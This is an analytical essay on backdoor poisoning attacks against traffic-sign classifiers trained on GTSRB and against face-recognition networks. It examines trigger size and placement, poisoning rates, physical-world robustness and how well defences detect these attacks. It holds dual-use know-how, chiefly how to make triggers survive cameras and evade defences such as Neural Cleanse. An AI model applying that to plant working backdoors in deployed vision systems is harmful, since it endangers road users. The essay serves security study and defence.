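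Some defences inspect a trained network and classify it as clean or backdoored. On GTSRB, the result can depend more on the type of network than on whether it has a backdoor. Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored version of each of four deep networks and ran Neural Cleanse on all of them. It flagged both versions of VGG19 and ResNet101 as backdoored, and neither version of the other two. All four backdoored networks had attack success rates above 99%.

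### The stamp as a real object

It is possible to work out how big the white square would be on a road. Take a round sign 60 cm across. The Bochum group left a border of 10% on each side, so the crop covers 72 cm. Resizing to 32 pixels makes each pixel 2.25 cm wide, and a 3-pixel square is then

$$3 \times \frac{72\ \text{cm}}{32} = 6.75\ \text{cm}$$

across, a little smaller than the usual Post-it note. A single pixel, which was enough for a 92% success rate, would be a white spot about 2 cm wide. The 6-by-6 square in a 128-by-128 picture comes to 3.4 cm.

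The 3-pixel square represents a slightly greater width on small signs, because their borders are wider in proportion. A sign only 15 pixels wide sits in a 25-pixel crop that covers a full metre, so the square represents 9.4 cm. The stamp therefore grows and shrinks roughly in step with the sign, as a real sticker would.

Its position is less realistic, because it lies in the background, like the square in the Neural Cleanse paper. After resizing, a round sign fills a circle with a radius of 13.3 pixels around the centre of the picture. The corner of the white square nearest to the centre is 18.4 pixels away from it. On the road, that is 11 cm beyond the rim of the sign:

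$$18.4 \times 2.25\ \text{cm} - 30\ \text{cm} \approx 11\ \text{cm}$$

An attacker would have to hang a white card to the lower right of the sign, perhaps on a bracket. Any corner square up to 6 pixels wide, including all five widths that Wu and colleagues tried, misses a round sign completely. The 3-pixel square does overlap the bottom right tip of the triangular danger signs, but only by a third of a pixel.

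Qiu and colleagues removed the border, which brings the sign closer to the corner. Their triangle covers 3.5% of the picture, or about 36 pixels. If it is a right-angled triangle in the corner, it would still just miss a round sign, because its long side passes 6.0 pixels from the corner and the sign's rim comes no closer than 6.6 pixels. However, *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks* describes a yellow square that imitates a sticker on the sign, and Xiang and colleagues' random positions must sometimes fall on the sign's face.

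The stamp is also cleaner than a real object would look in a photograph. The software writes the same nine pure white pixels into every file, even when the sign itself is a dark blur. If an attacker fixed a white card 6.75 cm wide beside the sign, its appearance would change from picture to picture. When the sign is 15 pixels wide, the card would be 1.7 pixels wide, and its white would blend with whatever is behind it. When the sign is 222 pixels wide, the largest in the dataset, the card would be 25 pixels wide. It would look grey in a dark photograph and smear along with the sign in a shaky one.

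These calculations follow from the published settings and how the Bochum group cropped the images. They show that the usual test leaves out the variation a camera would add, but not how much that variation would lower the success rate.

### Counting the altered pictures

Poisoning a few percent of GTSRB's training set can add more pictures to the target class than it originally had, because the dataset has 43 classes and the attacker usually gives every altered picture the same label. An average class has 912 training pictures and the largest has 2,250. The 20 km/h limit, which is the target in Wu and colleagues' toolkit, has 210.

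| Poisoning rate | Altered pictures | Compared with the average class | Compared with the largest class | Compared with the 20 km/h class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 | 0.04 times | 0.02 times | 0.2 times |
| 0.5% | 196 | 0.2 times | 0.1 times | 0.9 times |
| 1% | 392 | 0.4 times | 0.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 5% | 1,960 | 2.1 times | 0.9 times | 9 times |
| 10% | 3,921 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times | 19 times |

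At a 5% poisoning rate, the training set has about 2,160 pictures labelled 20 km/h, and only some 200 of them show a 20 km/h sign. This makes one of the rarest labels the most common, slightly ahead of the 50 km/h limit. At 10%, it is twice as common as any other. A developer who counted the labels would see that something was wrong, without needing any of the defences that researchers test on these networks.

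On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Wu and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 0.1% so that the altered pictures would not far outnumber the real ones in the target class. The same rule would cap the GTSRB attack on the 20 km/h class at about 0.5%.

The imbalance is milder with a larger target class. Xu and colleagues' 1,960 altered pictures roughly doubled the 30 km/h class. They also tried the 50 km/h limit and the priority-road sign as targets, and both of their attacks succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on each. But all three are among the largest classes, so these results don't show what happens with a rare target class.

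### A threshold in a different unit

Li and colleagues hid a line of text in the lowest bits of each picture and looked for the least poisoning that still gave a strong attack. They report 0.04 for CIFAR-10, with a success rate of 96.6%, and 0.22 for GTSRB, with 95.11%. The 0.22 is not a percentage, and these figures don't establish that GTSRB takes five times as much poisoning.

The thresholds, 0.04 for CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for GTSRB, are fractions of a single class. The trigger in this experiment had to work on only one class, so Li and colleagues altered pictures from that class alone and calculated the rate within it. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training pictures, so 0.04 is 200 pictures. An average GTSRB class has 912, so 0.22 is 201 pictures. As shares of the whole training set, the thresholds are about 0.4% and 0.5%.

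So the two datasets may have needed almost the same number of altered pictures, with most of the fivefold gap coming from GTSRB's smaller classes. The match depends on which GTSRB class Li and colleagues used for the threshold, which is unclear. A share of 0.22 would be 46 pictures in the smallest class and 495 in the largest. Misread as a share of the entire training set, it would be more than 8,600.

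Li and colleagues also ran a control that few others include. They gave the chosen pictures the wrong label but left out the hidden text. The resulting networks assigned at most 2% of the test pictures to the target class, compared with 93% to 99% when the text was there. The misreadings therefore depended on the hidden text, not on the wrong labels alone.

### Thirty pictures of each sign

GTSRB's training set is grouped into about 1,307 tracks, each containing 30 pictures of one sign. Researchers who choose pictures at random to poison ignore this grouping. If they poison 5% of the pictures, the chance that none of a given sign's 30 pictures is altered is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. The altered pictures are therefore spread over roughly 1,030 signs, and a typical altered picture has 27 or 28 unaltered pictures of the same sign in the training set.

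Poisoning only some of the frames of a sign probably helps the attacker. Two consecutive frames of one 70 km/h sign are nearly identical, so when only one of them has the white square and the label "20", little besides the square could explain the different labels. An attacker who contributed their own photographs to a training set could not control whether it also contained clean pictures of the same signs.

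They would also have a harder time collecting the pictures, because taking 1,960 photographs with a real sticker, at 30 per sign, would mean putting stickers on about 65 signs. The stamped version shows the network the trigger on a thousand different signs and backgrounds, which should make the backdoor generalise better. Both points are inferred from the structure of the dataset, not measured.

Wu and colleagues compared random selection of the pictures to poison with three other rules on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, such as taking the pictures that a clean network was least sure about. The choice mattered at a poisoning rate of 1%, where random selection and one of the other rules generally did better than the remaining two. At 10%, most rules gave similar results. They did not look at tracks, but the least certain pictures in GTSRB are probably the small, blurred ones from the start of an approach,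 so choosing them may also change which part of each track the attacker alters.

The grouping into tracks also matters for held-out data. Researchers often set aside some training pictures to check progress or tune a defence. If they choose a tenth of the pictures at random, nearly all of them have near-copies among the pictures the network trained on, so the check is too easy. The official test set avoids this because the Bochum group didn't split any track between the training and test sets. The clean accuracies and success rates in the tables above come from that test set.

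Defences are more exposed to the problem. In Wu and colleagues' toolkit, many of them repair the network using a known-clean 5% of the training data. Those pictures show physical signs that the network has already learned, sometimes the same signs whose pictures the attacker stamped. A company that bought a network from a supplier would more likely have its own photographs of other signs. It is hard to predict whether a defence would do worse with those. One test would be to split both the poisoned and the clean pictures by whole tracks, so that no sign appears in both, and rerun the same attacks and defences.

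## What do the cropped images leave out of sign recognition on the road?

A GTSRB classifier starts with a picture in which a person has already found the sign, but a car has to find the sign itself. Suppose the trigger is a 7 cm square sticker on a round speed limit sign 60 cm across. A camera near the rear-view mirror films the sign, and the car shows the limit to the driver on a screen, as Menon (2026) explains in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*. Some cars also pass the result to the cruise control. GTSRB tests one of the several steps between the camera and the screen.

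### From the windscreen to the dashboard

The camera first sets its exposure and turns its sensor's raw readings into a colour picture. GTSRB covers this step well for the signs. The Bochum group used automatic exposure, and Stallkamp and colleagues converted the raw recordings to colour, so the pictures have real glare and shadow. Software adds a stamped trigger after these steps, so the glare and shadow don't affect it. The set also has no night pictures. At night, a sign's surface reflects headlight beams back to the car but a paper sticker doesn't, so the sticker would probably look like a dark patch.

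Those gaps make triggers look more effective than they would be on the road, but another gap hides an option that attackers would have there. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) write in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that carmakers often leave out the infrared filter because it makes cameras worse in low light. Such a camera records light that people can't see, so an attacker could shine a trigger onto a sign without any driver noticing. Researchers can't test this with GTSRB's existing images.

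The software then searches the frame for signs, a step that GTSRB leaves out. A sticker may work against the attacker here, because the detector can miss a sign that looks odd, and the classifier then never receives it. *ShapeShifter* (2018) includes photographs of real stop signs with graffiti, stickers or foreign wording that an ordinary detector got wrong. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

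If the system has a separate classifier, the software next cuts out the sign, resizes the crop and sends it to that classifier. GTSRB images are also cropped, but people drew the boxes. A detector's box may be off-center and cut off the sticker. GTSRB does test the next step, in which the classifier names the sign in the crop.

A car's camera also takes many pictures of the same sign. At 50 km/h, the car takes 3.6 seconds to get from 60 m to 10 m before the sign, and a camera running at 25 frames a second takes 90 pictures in that time. GTSRB keeps 30 pictures of each approach, but researchers score each picture separately, whereas a car can combine its readings. A majority vote would hide the failures of a trigger that fails in one or two pictures of every approach, but not those of a trigger that fails in every picture of a few signs. The usual score can be the same for both triggers.

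*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects from frame to frame makes evasion attacks harder but doesn't stop them. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that tracking normally keeps a detection for less than three seconds, though many cars on sale keep a sign in memory until they have passed it.

Finally, the car may compare the sign with a map. GTSRB has no locations, so reading a 30 km/h sign as 120 counts as a successful attack even if every map lists the street as 30. Zimmer and colleagues note that map data is often missing or out of date on new roads and at construction sites. They also expect that a car would brake if it read 20 km/h where the map gave 80. They did not test this, but if they are right, a map protects better against false high limits than against false low ones.

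### Where a separate classifier fits

Only some systems have a component that does GTSRB's task. Zimmer and colleagues describe two designs. In a two-stage pipeline, one network finds anything that looks like a sign and a second network classifies it, which suits systems that must distinguish many kinds of sign. In a single-stage design, one network does both, which is faster but works less well as the number of classes grows.

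YOLO, a widely used single-stage detector, locates and classifies objects in one network, so it never passes a cropped sign to a separate classifier such as one trained on GTSRB. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes YOLO's second version, which divides the picture into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell. Each box has a position, a size, a confidence that it contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The software then discards boxes with low scores and merges those that overlap. To plant a backdoor in YOLO, an attacker would have to poison whole frames with boxes marked on them.

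The term "two-stage" is confusing because researchers also use it for Faster R-CNN, the kind of detector used in the BadNets road-sign experiment. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies what is in them, but both parts belong to one network that learns from whole frames, so a classifier trained on GTSRB doesn't fit into it either.

Hanel and Stilla (2018), in *Traffic sign detection and recognition with convolutional neural networks*, built a pipeline that finds signs in street scenes and classifies them with a network trained on GTSRB's 43 classes. They slid a window over each scene, and a first network decided whether each 32-by-32-pixel patch contained a sign. Several overlapping patches usually contained the same sign, so they grouped these into one detection. They then fitted an ellipse to the sign's outline, re-centred the patch on it and passed the patch to the GTSRB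 network.

The first network classified 97.2% of its test patches correctly, and the second 93.4%. Both figures are probably too high, because Hanel and Stilla set aside a random fifth of the samples for testing, so images from the same track could end up in both the training and test sets.

Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019), in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, give a practical reason for separating detection from classification. They first tried using one detector to both find signs and sort them into 313 classes, but the results were unacceptable. They suspected that small signs lost too much detail inside the detector and that most training examples were signs outside the 313 classes. A separate, fairly small classifier worked much better. They trained it on the detector's own crops, including pieces of background, and gave it outputs for "other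 sign" and "not a sign", which classifiers trained on GTSRB normally lack.

For a backdoor in the second network of such a pipeline, the chance of a wrong reading in one frame is a product:

$$P(\text{target shown}) = P(\text{sign found}) \times P(\text{trigger in crop} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{target class} \mid \text{trigger in crop})$$

GTSRB results estimate only the classifier's attack success rate. If a detector found the marked sign in 80% of frames and the crop included the sticker in 90% of those, a classifier with a 95% attack success rate would give the attacker's answer in 68% of all frames. The 80% and 90% figures are invented, and the real ones would differ from car to car. Carmakers also keep their software closed, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a car has a separate classifier.

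### Datasets with whole frames

The Bochum researchers knew that finding signs was a separate problem, and two years after the GTSRB competition they published GTSDB, a benchmark for detection, which they defined as "pinpointing a traffic sign's location in natural images" (Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues, 2013). The public archive *German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark GTSDB* (Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues, 2019) still holds the data, which consists of 900 frames of 1360 by 800 pixels, 600 for training and 300 for testing. According to the competition's website, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, each frame has between zero and six signs, and the signs are 16 to 128 pixels wide. The competition counted only prohibitory, danger and mandatory signs, so missing a give-way sign did not lower an entrant's score.

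A sign 16 pixels across covers about 1/4,250 of a GTSDB frame. In a GTSRB image, the box around the sign covers at least a third of the area, and more than two thirds if the sign is large.

| Dataset | Pictures | Sign classes | Labelled signs | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 51,839 crops | 43 | one per picture | Germany |
| GTSDB | 900 frames | 43 | 852 | Germany |
| TT100K | 100,000 frames, 10,000 with signs | 221 | 26,349 | China |
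| Mapillary | 100,000 frames, 52,453 fully labelled | 313 | 257,543 in the fully labelled frames | worldwide |

The counts for the last three come from Ertler and colleagues. For GTSDB and TT100K, they counted only signs with public labels. The Mapillary total also includes signs in test frames, whose labels they kept private. Of the Mapillary signs, 206,388 have public labels. GTSDB's 852 signs average about 20 per class, which is probably too few for the usual backdoor experiment, but the two larger sets don't have that problem. Nine in ten TT100K frames have no sign, so a researcher can count how often a detector finds one that isn't there. Mapillary's pictures come from cameras by more than 200 manufacturers, and annotators marked signs that are partly hidden or too unclear to name, as well as things that only look like signs, such as car stickers and reflections.

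### How small the sticker gets

The width of an object in a camera's picture is

$$\text{pixels} = \frac{\text{focal length in pixels} \times \text{width of the object}}{\text{distance}}$$

A camera that takes frames 1,360 pixels wide, like the Bochum group's, has a focal length of about 1,360 pixels if its horizontal field of view is 53 degrees. At 30 m, a sign 0.6 m wide would then be 1,360 × 0.6 / 30 = 27.2 pixels wide. The field of view is an assumption, and a lens with twice the focal length would double every sign's width in the image.

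Many detectors shrink the frame before they search it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) give YOLO's input as 448 by 448 pixels in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, so the last two columns show the same objects in a frame shrunk to that width.

| Distance | Sign | 7 cm sticker | Sign, shrunk frame | Sticker, shrunk frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 81.6 px | 9.5 px | 26.9 px | 3.1 px |
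| 30 m | 27.2 px | 3.2 px | 9.0 px | 1.0 px |
| 60 m | 13.6 px | 1.6 px | 4.5 px | 0.5 px |

In the full frame, the sticker becomes narrower than one pixel at 95 m, when the sign is less than nine pixels wide and hardly legible anyway. In the shrunk frame, this happens at 31 m. Even a sticker slightly wider than a pixel usually falls across two, so its colour mixes with the sign's.

GTSRB's smallest signs are 15 pixels wide, the width of this sign at 54 m. At 60 m it would be too small for the dataset. So GTSRB includes fairly distant signs, but someone has already found and cropped each one at full resolution. Resizing a small crop to 32 pixels makes the sticker larger without adding detail.

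Detectors also do worst on small signs. Ertler and colleagues scored their detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses signs or marks things that aren't signs. With frames up to 4,000 pixels wide, their best detector scored 93.7 on signs larger than 96 by 96 pixels and 74.0 on signs smaller than 32 by 32. When they limited frames to 2,048 pixels, the score on small signs dropped to 56.6. With the assumed camera, the 60 cm sign counts as small beyond 25 m.

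Classifiers also lose accuracy on small crops, though less. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on more than a million sign crops. ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, got 92.6% right overall and 87.7% on crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. The best model's accuracy fell from 95.3% overall to 93.1% on these small crops.

### Cases that never reach a set of crops

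A GTSRB classifier must assign one of 43 sign labels to every picture, so it will label even a crop of a round advertisement as a sign. GTSRB scores don't measure this kind of error, or how often a system misses a sign. An attacker might prefer to make a stop sign go undetected, or to make a system detect a sign on a bare wall, but a GTSRB experiment can measure only a change from one label to another.

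The position of the box matters too. Researchers usually count a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half the area that the two cover together. If a box of the right size slides sideways by a fraction $s$ of the sign's width, this ratio is

$$\frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

which equals one half when $s$ is one third. A box can therefore miss the sign by 20 cm and still count as correct. If the sticker is at the edge of the sign on the wrong side, it is then completely outside the box, and a 10% border doesn't bring it back. Most boxes are better than this, but Hanel and Stilla found that classification suffers when they aren't. Their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points when they shifted the test patches at random by up to half a patch. They also found that their software sometimes merged two small neighbouring signs into one.

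Supplementary plates are missing as well. Many German signs have a white plate underneath that limits the rule to certain hours, to lorries or to wet roads. GTSRB's images end just past the sign, so they show at most a thin strip of the plate. If the plate limits an 80 sign to wet roads, a network can read "80" correctly and still give the driver the wrong limit on a dry road. A sticker on the plate would also be outside a crop made like GTSRB's, although a detector working on the whole frame could still respond to it.

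Networks can do worse on signs from countries missing from their training data. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, trained a network on GTSRB and found that it couldn't recognise American stop signs, even though both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP. They had to add 150 American pictures to the training set. Zhao and colleagues tested the reverse case by training their 19 models without any German pictures. The models scored between 90.1% and 95.0% on GTSRB, compared with more than 99% for good networks trained on the set itself. Part of the gap is because these models had 454 classes to choose from, which made the task harder.

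Germany has also changed its signs since the Bochum group filmed them in 2010. In 2020 it introduced a sign that forbids cars to overtake bicycles and motorcycles. A GTSRB classifier has no label for this sign and would probably classify it as the general no-overtaking sign. That mistake would occur even without a backdoor, so a researcher testing on today's roads would need to measure such errors first.

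### The dispute over stop signs

In 2017 and 2018, two groups argued about whether evasion attacks on sign classifiers matter for cars. Unlike backdoors, these attacks target untampered networks.

Lu and colleagues opened the argument in July 2017. They altered pictures of stop signs in three ways, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints and 29% of those altered with one of the stronger methods. At 1.5 m it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack no longer had any visible effect. Lu and colleagues concluded that a change of distance destroys the pattern. But YOLO missed most of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m, so the attack had few detections to prevent. One coarser pattern, made to fool a classifier, worked better from further away. At 1.5 m, YOLO detected 7% of the prints with that pattern and 30% of the unaltered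 ones. That test had only 30 prints, so these percentages represent about two detections and nine.

In the same month, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues presented posters and stickers that made two classifiers misread real stop signs from many distances and angles. They had trained one of the classifiers on GTSRB with American stop signs added. For each test they cropped the sign out of the frame and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels. In October, Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They argued that nothing in a car receives neatly cropped signs, so "there is no particular threat posed by an attack on a road sign classifier".

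They suggested several reasons for the result. Accurate cropping and resizing removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle, so the pattern is always about the same size. In a detector, the box shifts around the sign, and the background also influences the label. An attacker also needs to change fewer pixels in a 32-pixel crop. These reasons are all plausible, but they didn't test them separately. Their remark about classifiers also goes too far for a two-stage pipeline, where the second network does receive crops, though less neat ones.

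By December 2017, three of the four sceptics had fooled detectors themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) computed three patterns from videos of a camera approaching stop signs. All three worked when software placed them in new videos. When they printed the patterns and stuck them on a real sign, two only occasionally fooled the Faster R-CNN detector. The third, which changed the sign's appearance drastically, worked better.

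Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues replied in the same month with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which presented a video in which YOLO detected a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close to it. They gave full results in their 2018 paper. Their earlier kind of pattern had failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they placed and rotated the sign at random while computing the new pattern. They also made the pattern smoother so that it would work from further away. They computed it for YOLO, then also tested it on Faster R-CNN. The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector missed the stop sign.

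| Setting | YOLO, poster | YOLO, stickers | Faster R-CNN, poster | Faster R-CNN, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Physical patterns can fool detectors, but their success rates are lower outdoors and fall sharply on a detector that the attackers didn't design for. Eykholt and colleagues don't report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign in the same conditions. Their videos also started only 30 feet (9 m) from the sign, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about 0.7 seconds. A car would normally need to detect a stop sign from much farther away. The stickers worked especially badly once part of the sign had left the frame, whereas some of the poster's pattern was always visible.

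The objection about distance applies less to backdoors. The 2017 attackers relied on fine patterns that an already trained network happened to be sensitive to, and a camera easily blurs these away. A backdoor attacker can pick a plain square and train the network to respond to it at many sizes. The objection about testing the wrong system still applies in full. An attacker can't plant a backdoor in a YOLO-type detector by poisoning GTSRB's cropped images, because the detector's developers need whole frames to train it.

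## What happens when a stamped trigger becomes a real object?

In the usual GTSRB experiment, the stamp is identical in every altered training and test picture, but a camera would never record a real white card exactly the same way twice. The backdoor might survive this variation if the network has learned to label a sign as 20 km/h whenever a small white square appears anywhere in the picture, but it could fail on a slightly different photograph if the network has learned to respond only to pure white in three particular rows and columns.

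### How a photograph changes the trigger

Position probably matters most for a small stamp. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, using CIFAR-10, not GTSRB. They poisoned a quarter of the training set with a 3-by-3 black and grey square in the bottom right corner, then moved the square at test time. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with the square in its original place, but less than 50% of the time when the square was moved two or three pixels.

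CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, like most resized GTSRB pictures. At that width, two or three pixels in the crop of a 60 cm sign cover about 4.5 to 7 cm, so a detector's box placed 5 cm too far to one side would shift the trigger by about two pixels.

The set-up probably made the attack more fragile than it would be in practice. Li and colleagues randomly cropped the training pictures before adding the square, so the square never moved. A developer who received poisoned files would often randomly crop them too, which would shift the square by a few pixels and teach the network to tolerate some change in its position.

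A crooked sign also moves the trigger. The centre of the usual corner square is 20.5 pixels from the middle of the picture, so if the sign and its card tilt by 6 degrees, the square moves by

$$2 \times 20.5 \times \sin(3^\circ) \approx 2.1 \text{ pixels}$$

A sticker near the middle of the sign would move much less.

The viewing angle should matter less for road signs than for most objects. If a sign stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path, the camera sees it 6 degrees off-centre from 30 m away and 17 degrees off-centre from 10 m. At 17 degrees, the sign and its sticker look only 4% narrower, and resizing the crop to a square mostly undoes that. Cameras see other objects from a much wider range of angles. *Detector Collapse* (2024) describes detector tests in which the camera was 1 to 5 m from the trigger, at angles from 15 to 165 degrees. Triggers with a fixed pattern became much less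 reliable as the angle and distance changed.

Distance changes the trigger's size in the camera's frame, which matters to a detector. It matters less to a classifier, because resizing the cropped sign removes most of that change.

Li and colleagues found that making the grey pixels of their square trigger darker than in training sharply reduced the attack's success rate, but making them lighter had no effect. When they changed the brightness, contrast, hue or saturation of whole pictures, a black and white square still worked 100% of the time, probably because it still stood out from its surroundings. If so, an overcast day would weaken the attack less than dirt on the sticker or a shadow that falls only on it.

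Blur, compression and sensor noise remove fine detail, so they should harm faint triggers much more than bold ones. Li and colleagues added enough random noise to cut a network's clean accuracy from 94% to 36%, and the square trigger still worked every time. Printing adds errors before the camera takes a picture. *BadCLIP++* (2026) lists uneven colour saturation, ragged edges and small errors in size among the faults of ordinary laser printers.

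A real trigger may also be partly covered. *Trembling triggers* (Pasquini and Böhme, 2020) compared many changes to a trigger's shape and colour in face recognition, and found that misplacing the trigger and partly covering it weakened the attack most. The network responded in much the same way when the tests were repeated with real objects in front of a camera. This suggests that software can imitate at least some of the ways a physical trigger loses its effect.

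### Training the network to expect variation

An attacker who expects the trigger to vary can vary it in training. Li and colleagues randomly mirrored the poisoned pictures and shrank them by up to four pixels, filling the space around the edges with black. They did the same to the clean training pictures because the network might otherwise have learned the black edges as a second trigger. The table shows how often the square succeeded on CIFAR-10, depending on what they did to the test picture.

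| Change to the test picture | Fixed square, VGG-19 | Fixed square, ResNet-34 | Varied square, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mirrored left to right | 1.1% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels, placed at random | 22.7% | 14.9% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels, placed at random | 1.6% | 1.5% | 100% |

The recovery was complete, but only within the range the attackers had trained for. When Li and colleagues shrank test pictures by more than four pixels, the attack's success rate fell sharply. A real attacker would therefore have to guess how much the trigger will vary on the road. Li and colleagues also printed a few triggered pictures and photographed them from near and far. The network trained with variation gave the attacker's answer for every photograph they show, while the network trained on a fixed square gave it for none, but they report no success rate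 for this test.

None of the 2020 experiments used GTSRB. The group presented the attack again at a workshop in 2021, and Xu and colleagues later tested that version on GTSRB, entirely in software, at a poisoning rate of 5%. It succeeded 90.32% of the time, compared with 94.79% for the fixed white patch. Clean accuracy was 92.23%, compared with 97.39%, and a developer might well notice the roughly 650 additional mistakes on ordinary test pictures.

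On CIFAR-10, the same attack lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. The random mirroring may explain the difference. Mirroring a CIFAR-10 picture doesn't change its correct label, but it turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign, and GTSRB has several such pairs. This explanation works only if Xu and colleagues also mirrored clean pictures, as in the 2020 experiment.

Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, tested real objects as triggers in face recognition. The objects were a 6 cm black square, a black triangle and a pair of black-framed glasses. In each round of training, every poisoned photograph had a 50% chance of a random change to its rotation, viewing angle, size, brightness and noise.

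Without these changes, the triggers worked 91% to 96% of the time on average in easy conditions, with the person facing the camera, but only 5% to 11% of the time in difficult conditions. Training with the changes raised the rate in difficult conditions to between 78% and 82%. Adding more poisoned photographs did not have the same effect. With 50 of them in the training set, the attack succeeded in difficult conditions 15% of the time without the changes and 90% with them.

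These figures are rough, because Xue and colleagues took only 20 photographs per setting, and the result for the square ranged from 65% to 90% depending on the target person. They also combined the difficulties, so the results don't show which one had the largest effect. Their method alters the pictures again in every training round, so the attacker must control the training. An attacker who can only supply pictures could get some of the benefit by supplying several altered copies of each.

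Researchers who attack detectors have started to use everyday objects as triggers. *Detector Collapse* replaces the fixed pattern with features of a basketball, and the attack worked with a real ball in front of the camera. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug, photographed from several sides and inserted into training pictures at many positions and sizes.

### Real objects in face recognition

Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used seven everyday objects as triggers in their main experiment instead of stamping triggers onto the training pictures. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one. The study tested face recognition networks, which identify the person in a picture.

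The team photographed volunteers indoors and outdoors with a phone. They trained three existing image networks on large face collections, then retrained only the last layers on the volunteers' photographs. A quarter of the training photographs showed someone wearing the trigger and were labeled as the target person. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over all ten possible targets, and the share of backdoored networks that Neural Cleanse flagged.

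| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet | Flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 60% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 10% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 0% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 0% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% | 30% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% | not tested |

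Wenger and colleagues write that every trigger except the earrings succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the white tape on DenseNet did not. The earrings also reduced clean accuracy, to 92% on VGG16 and only 63% on DenseNet.

The earrings didn't fail just because of their small size, since the tattoos are about as small and worked well. When the team used editing software to move the earrings to the middle of the face, success on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses down to the neck, success fell from 99% to 81%. A map of the image regions that drove the network's decisions showed that the network relied on the face even when the earrings were present. On the other two networks, some triggers off the face still succeeded more than 90% of the time, but clean accuracy fell as low as 64%, apparently because the network had begun to associate ordinary facial features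 with the target person.

This seems to conflict with the GTSRB results, where a square in the background, outside a round sign, works about 95% of the time. The difference is probably due to training. Wenger and colleagues left most of each network's layers unchanged, and those layers had already learned to focus on faces. The toolkit experiments on GTSRB train on the poisoned pictures throughout, with an identical stamp each time, so the network can learn to respond to the corner. A developer who started from a network already trained on signs, and retrained only its last layers, might therefore be less vulnerable to a corner stamp, but none of these studies tested that.

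Physical triggers generally remained effective when the team added blur, compression and noise to the test photographs. The large ones, the bandana and the sunglasses, worked even when the network had trouble recognising people. Some smaller triggers became less effective as clean accuracy fell.

An attacker may not need staged photographs. The team cut pictures of the sunglasses and the bandana out of photographs, pasted them onto faces in the training set, and tested the network on people wearing the real things. The real objects worked about as often as the pasted ones. So a network trained on digitally inserted triggers can respond to the real object, at least when the inserted picture shows that object in a realistic place. These were the two largest triggers in the study, and both cover the face, so the result may not extend to a few white pixels beside a sign.

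Xue and colleagues object that Wenger and colleagues tested only ideal conditions, with people facing the camera at a suitable distance, and that the test photographs closely resembled the training ones. Xue and colleagues' own triggers also worked well in easy conditions and failed in hard ones, which supports the objection. But Wenger and colleagues trained with random rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, and they filmed volunteers in a new setting with a different phone, where the bandana still worked 95% of the time. That is some evidence against the objection, though only for one large trigger.

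The study also tested a yellow smiley sticker as a trigger in a small experiment on objects such as mugs and backpacks. The attack's success rate reached about 90% once the poisoning rate passed 5%. The pictures without a sticker came from ImageNet, while the team photographed the stickered objects in their own surroundings, so the network could have learned to tell the two sources apart rather than recognize the sticker. Photographs of the same objects without the sticker would have been a better check.

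### Defences and false alarms

Wenger and colleagues tested four defences that had all done well against stamped triggers. Against real objects, Neural Cleanse missed most of the backdoored networks (see the table). Spectral Signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, but removing the photographs it flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by less than 2%. Activation Clustering, which groups training pictures by how strongly they activate parts of the network, found 41% to 54% of the poisoned photographs but also flagged most of the clean ones. STRIP, which blends an incoming picture with clean ones and checks whether the network's answer stays suspiciously constant, caught 11% to 41% of the poisoned pictures.

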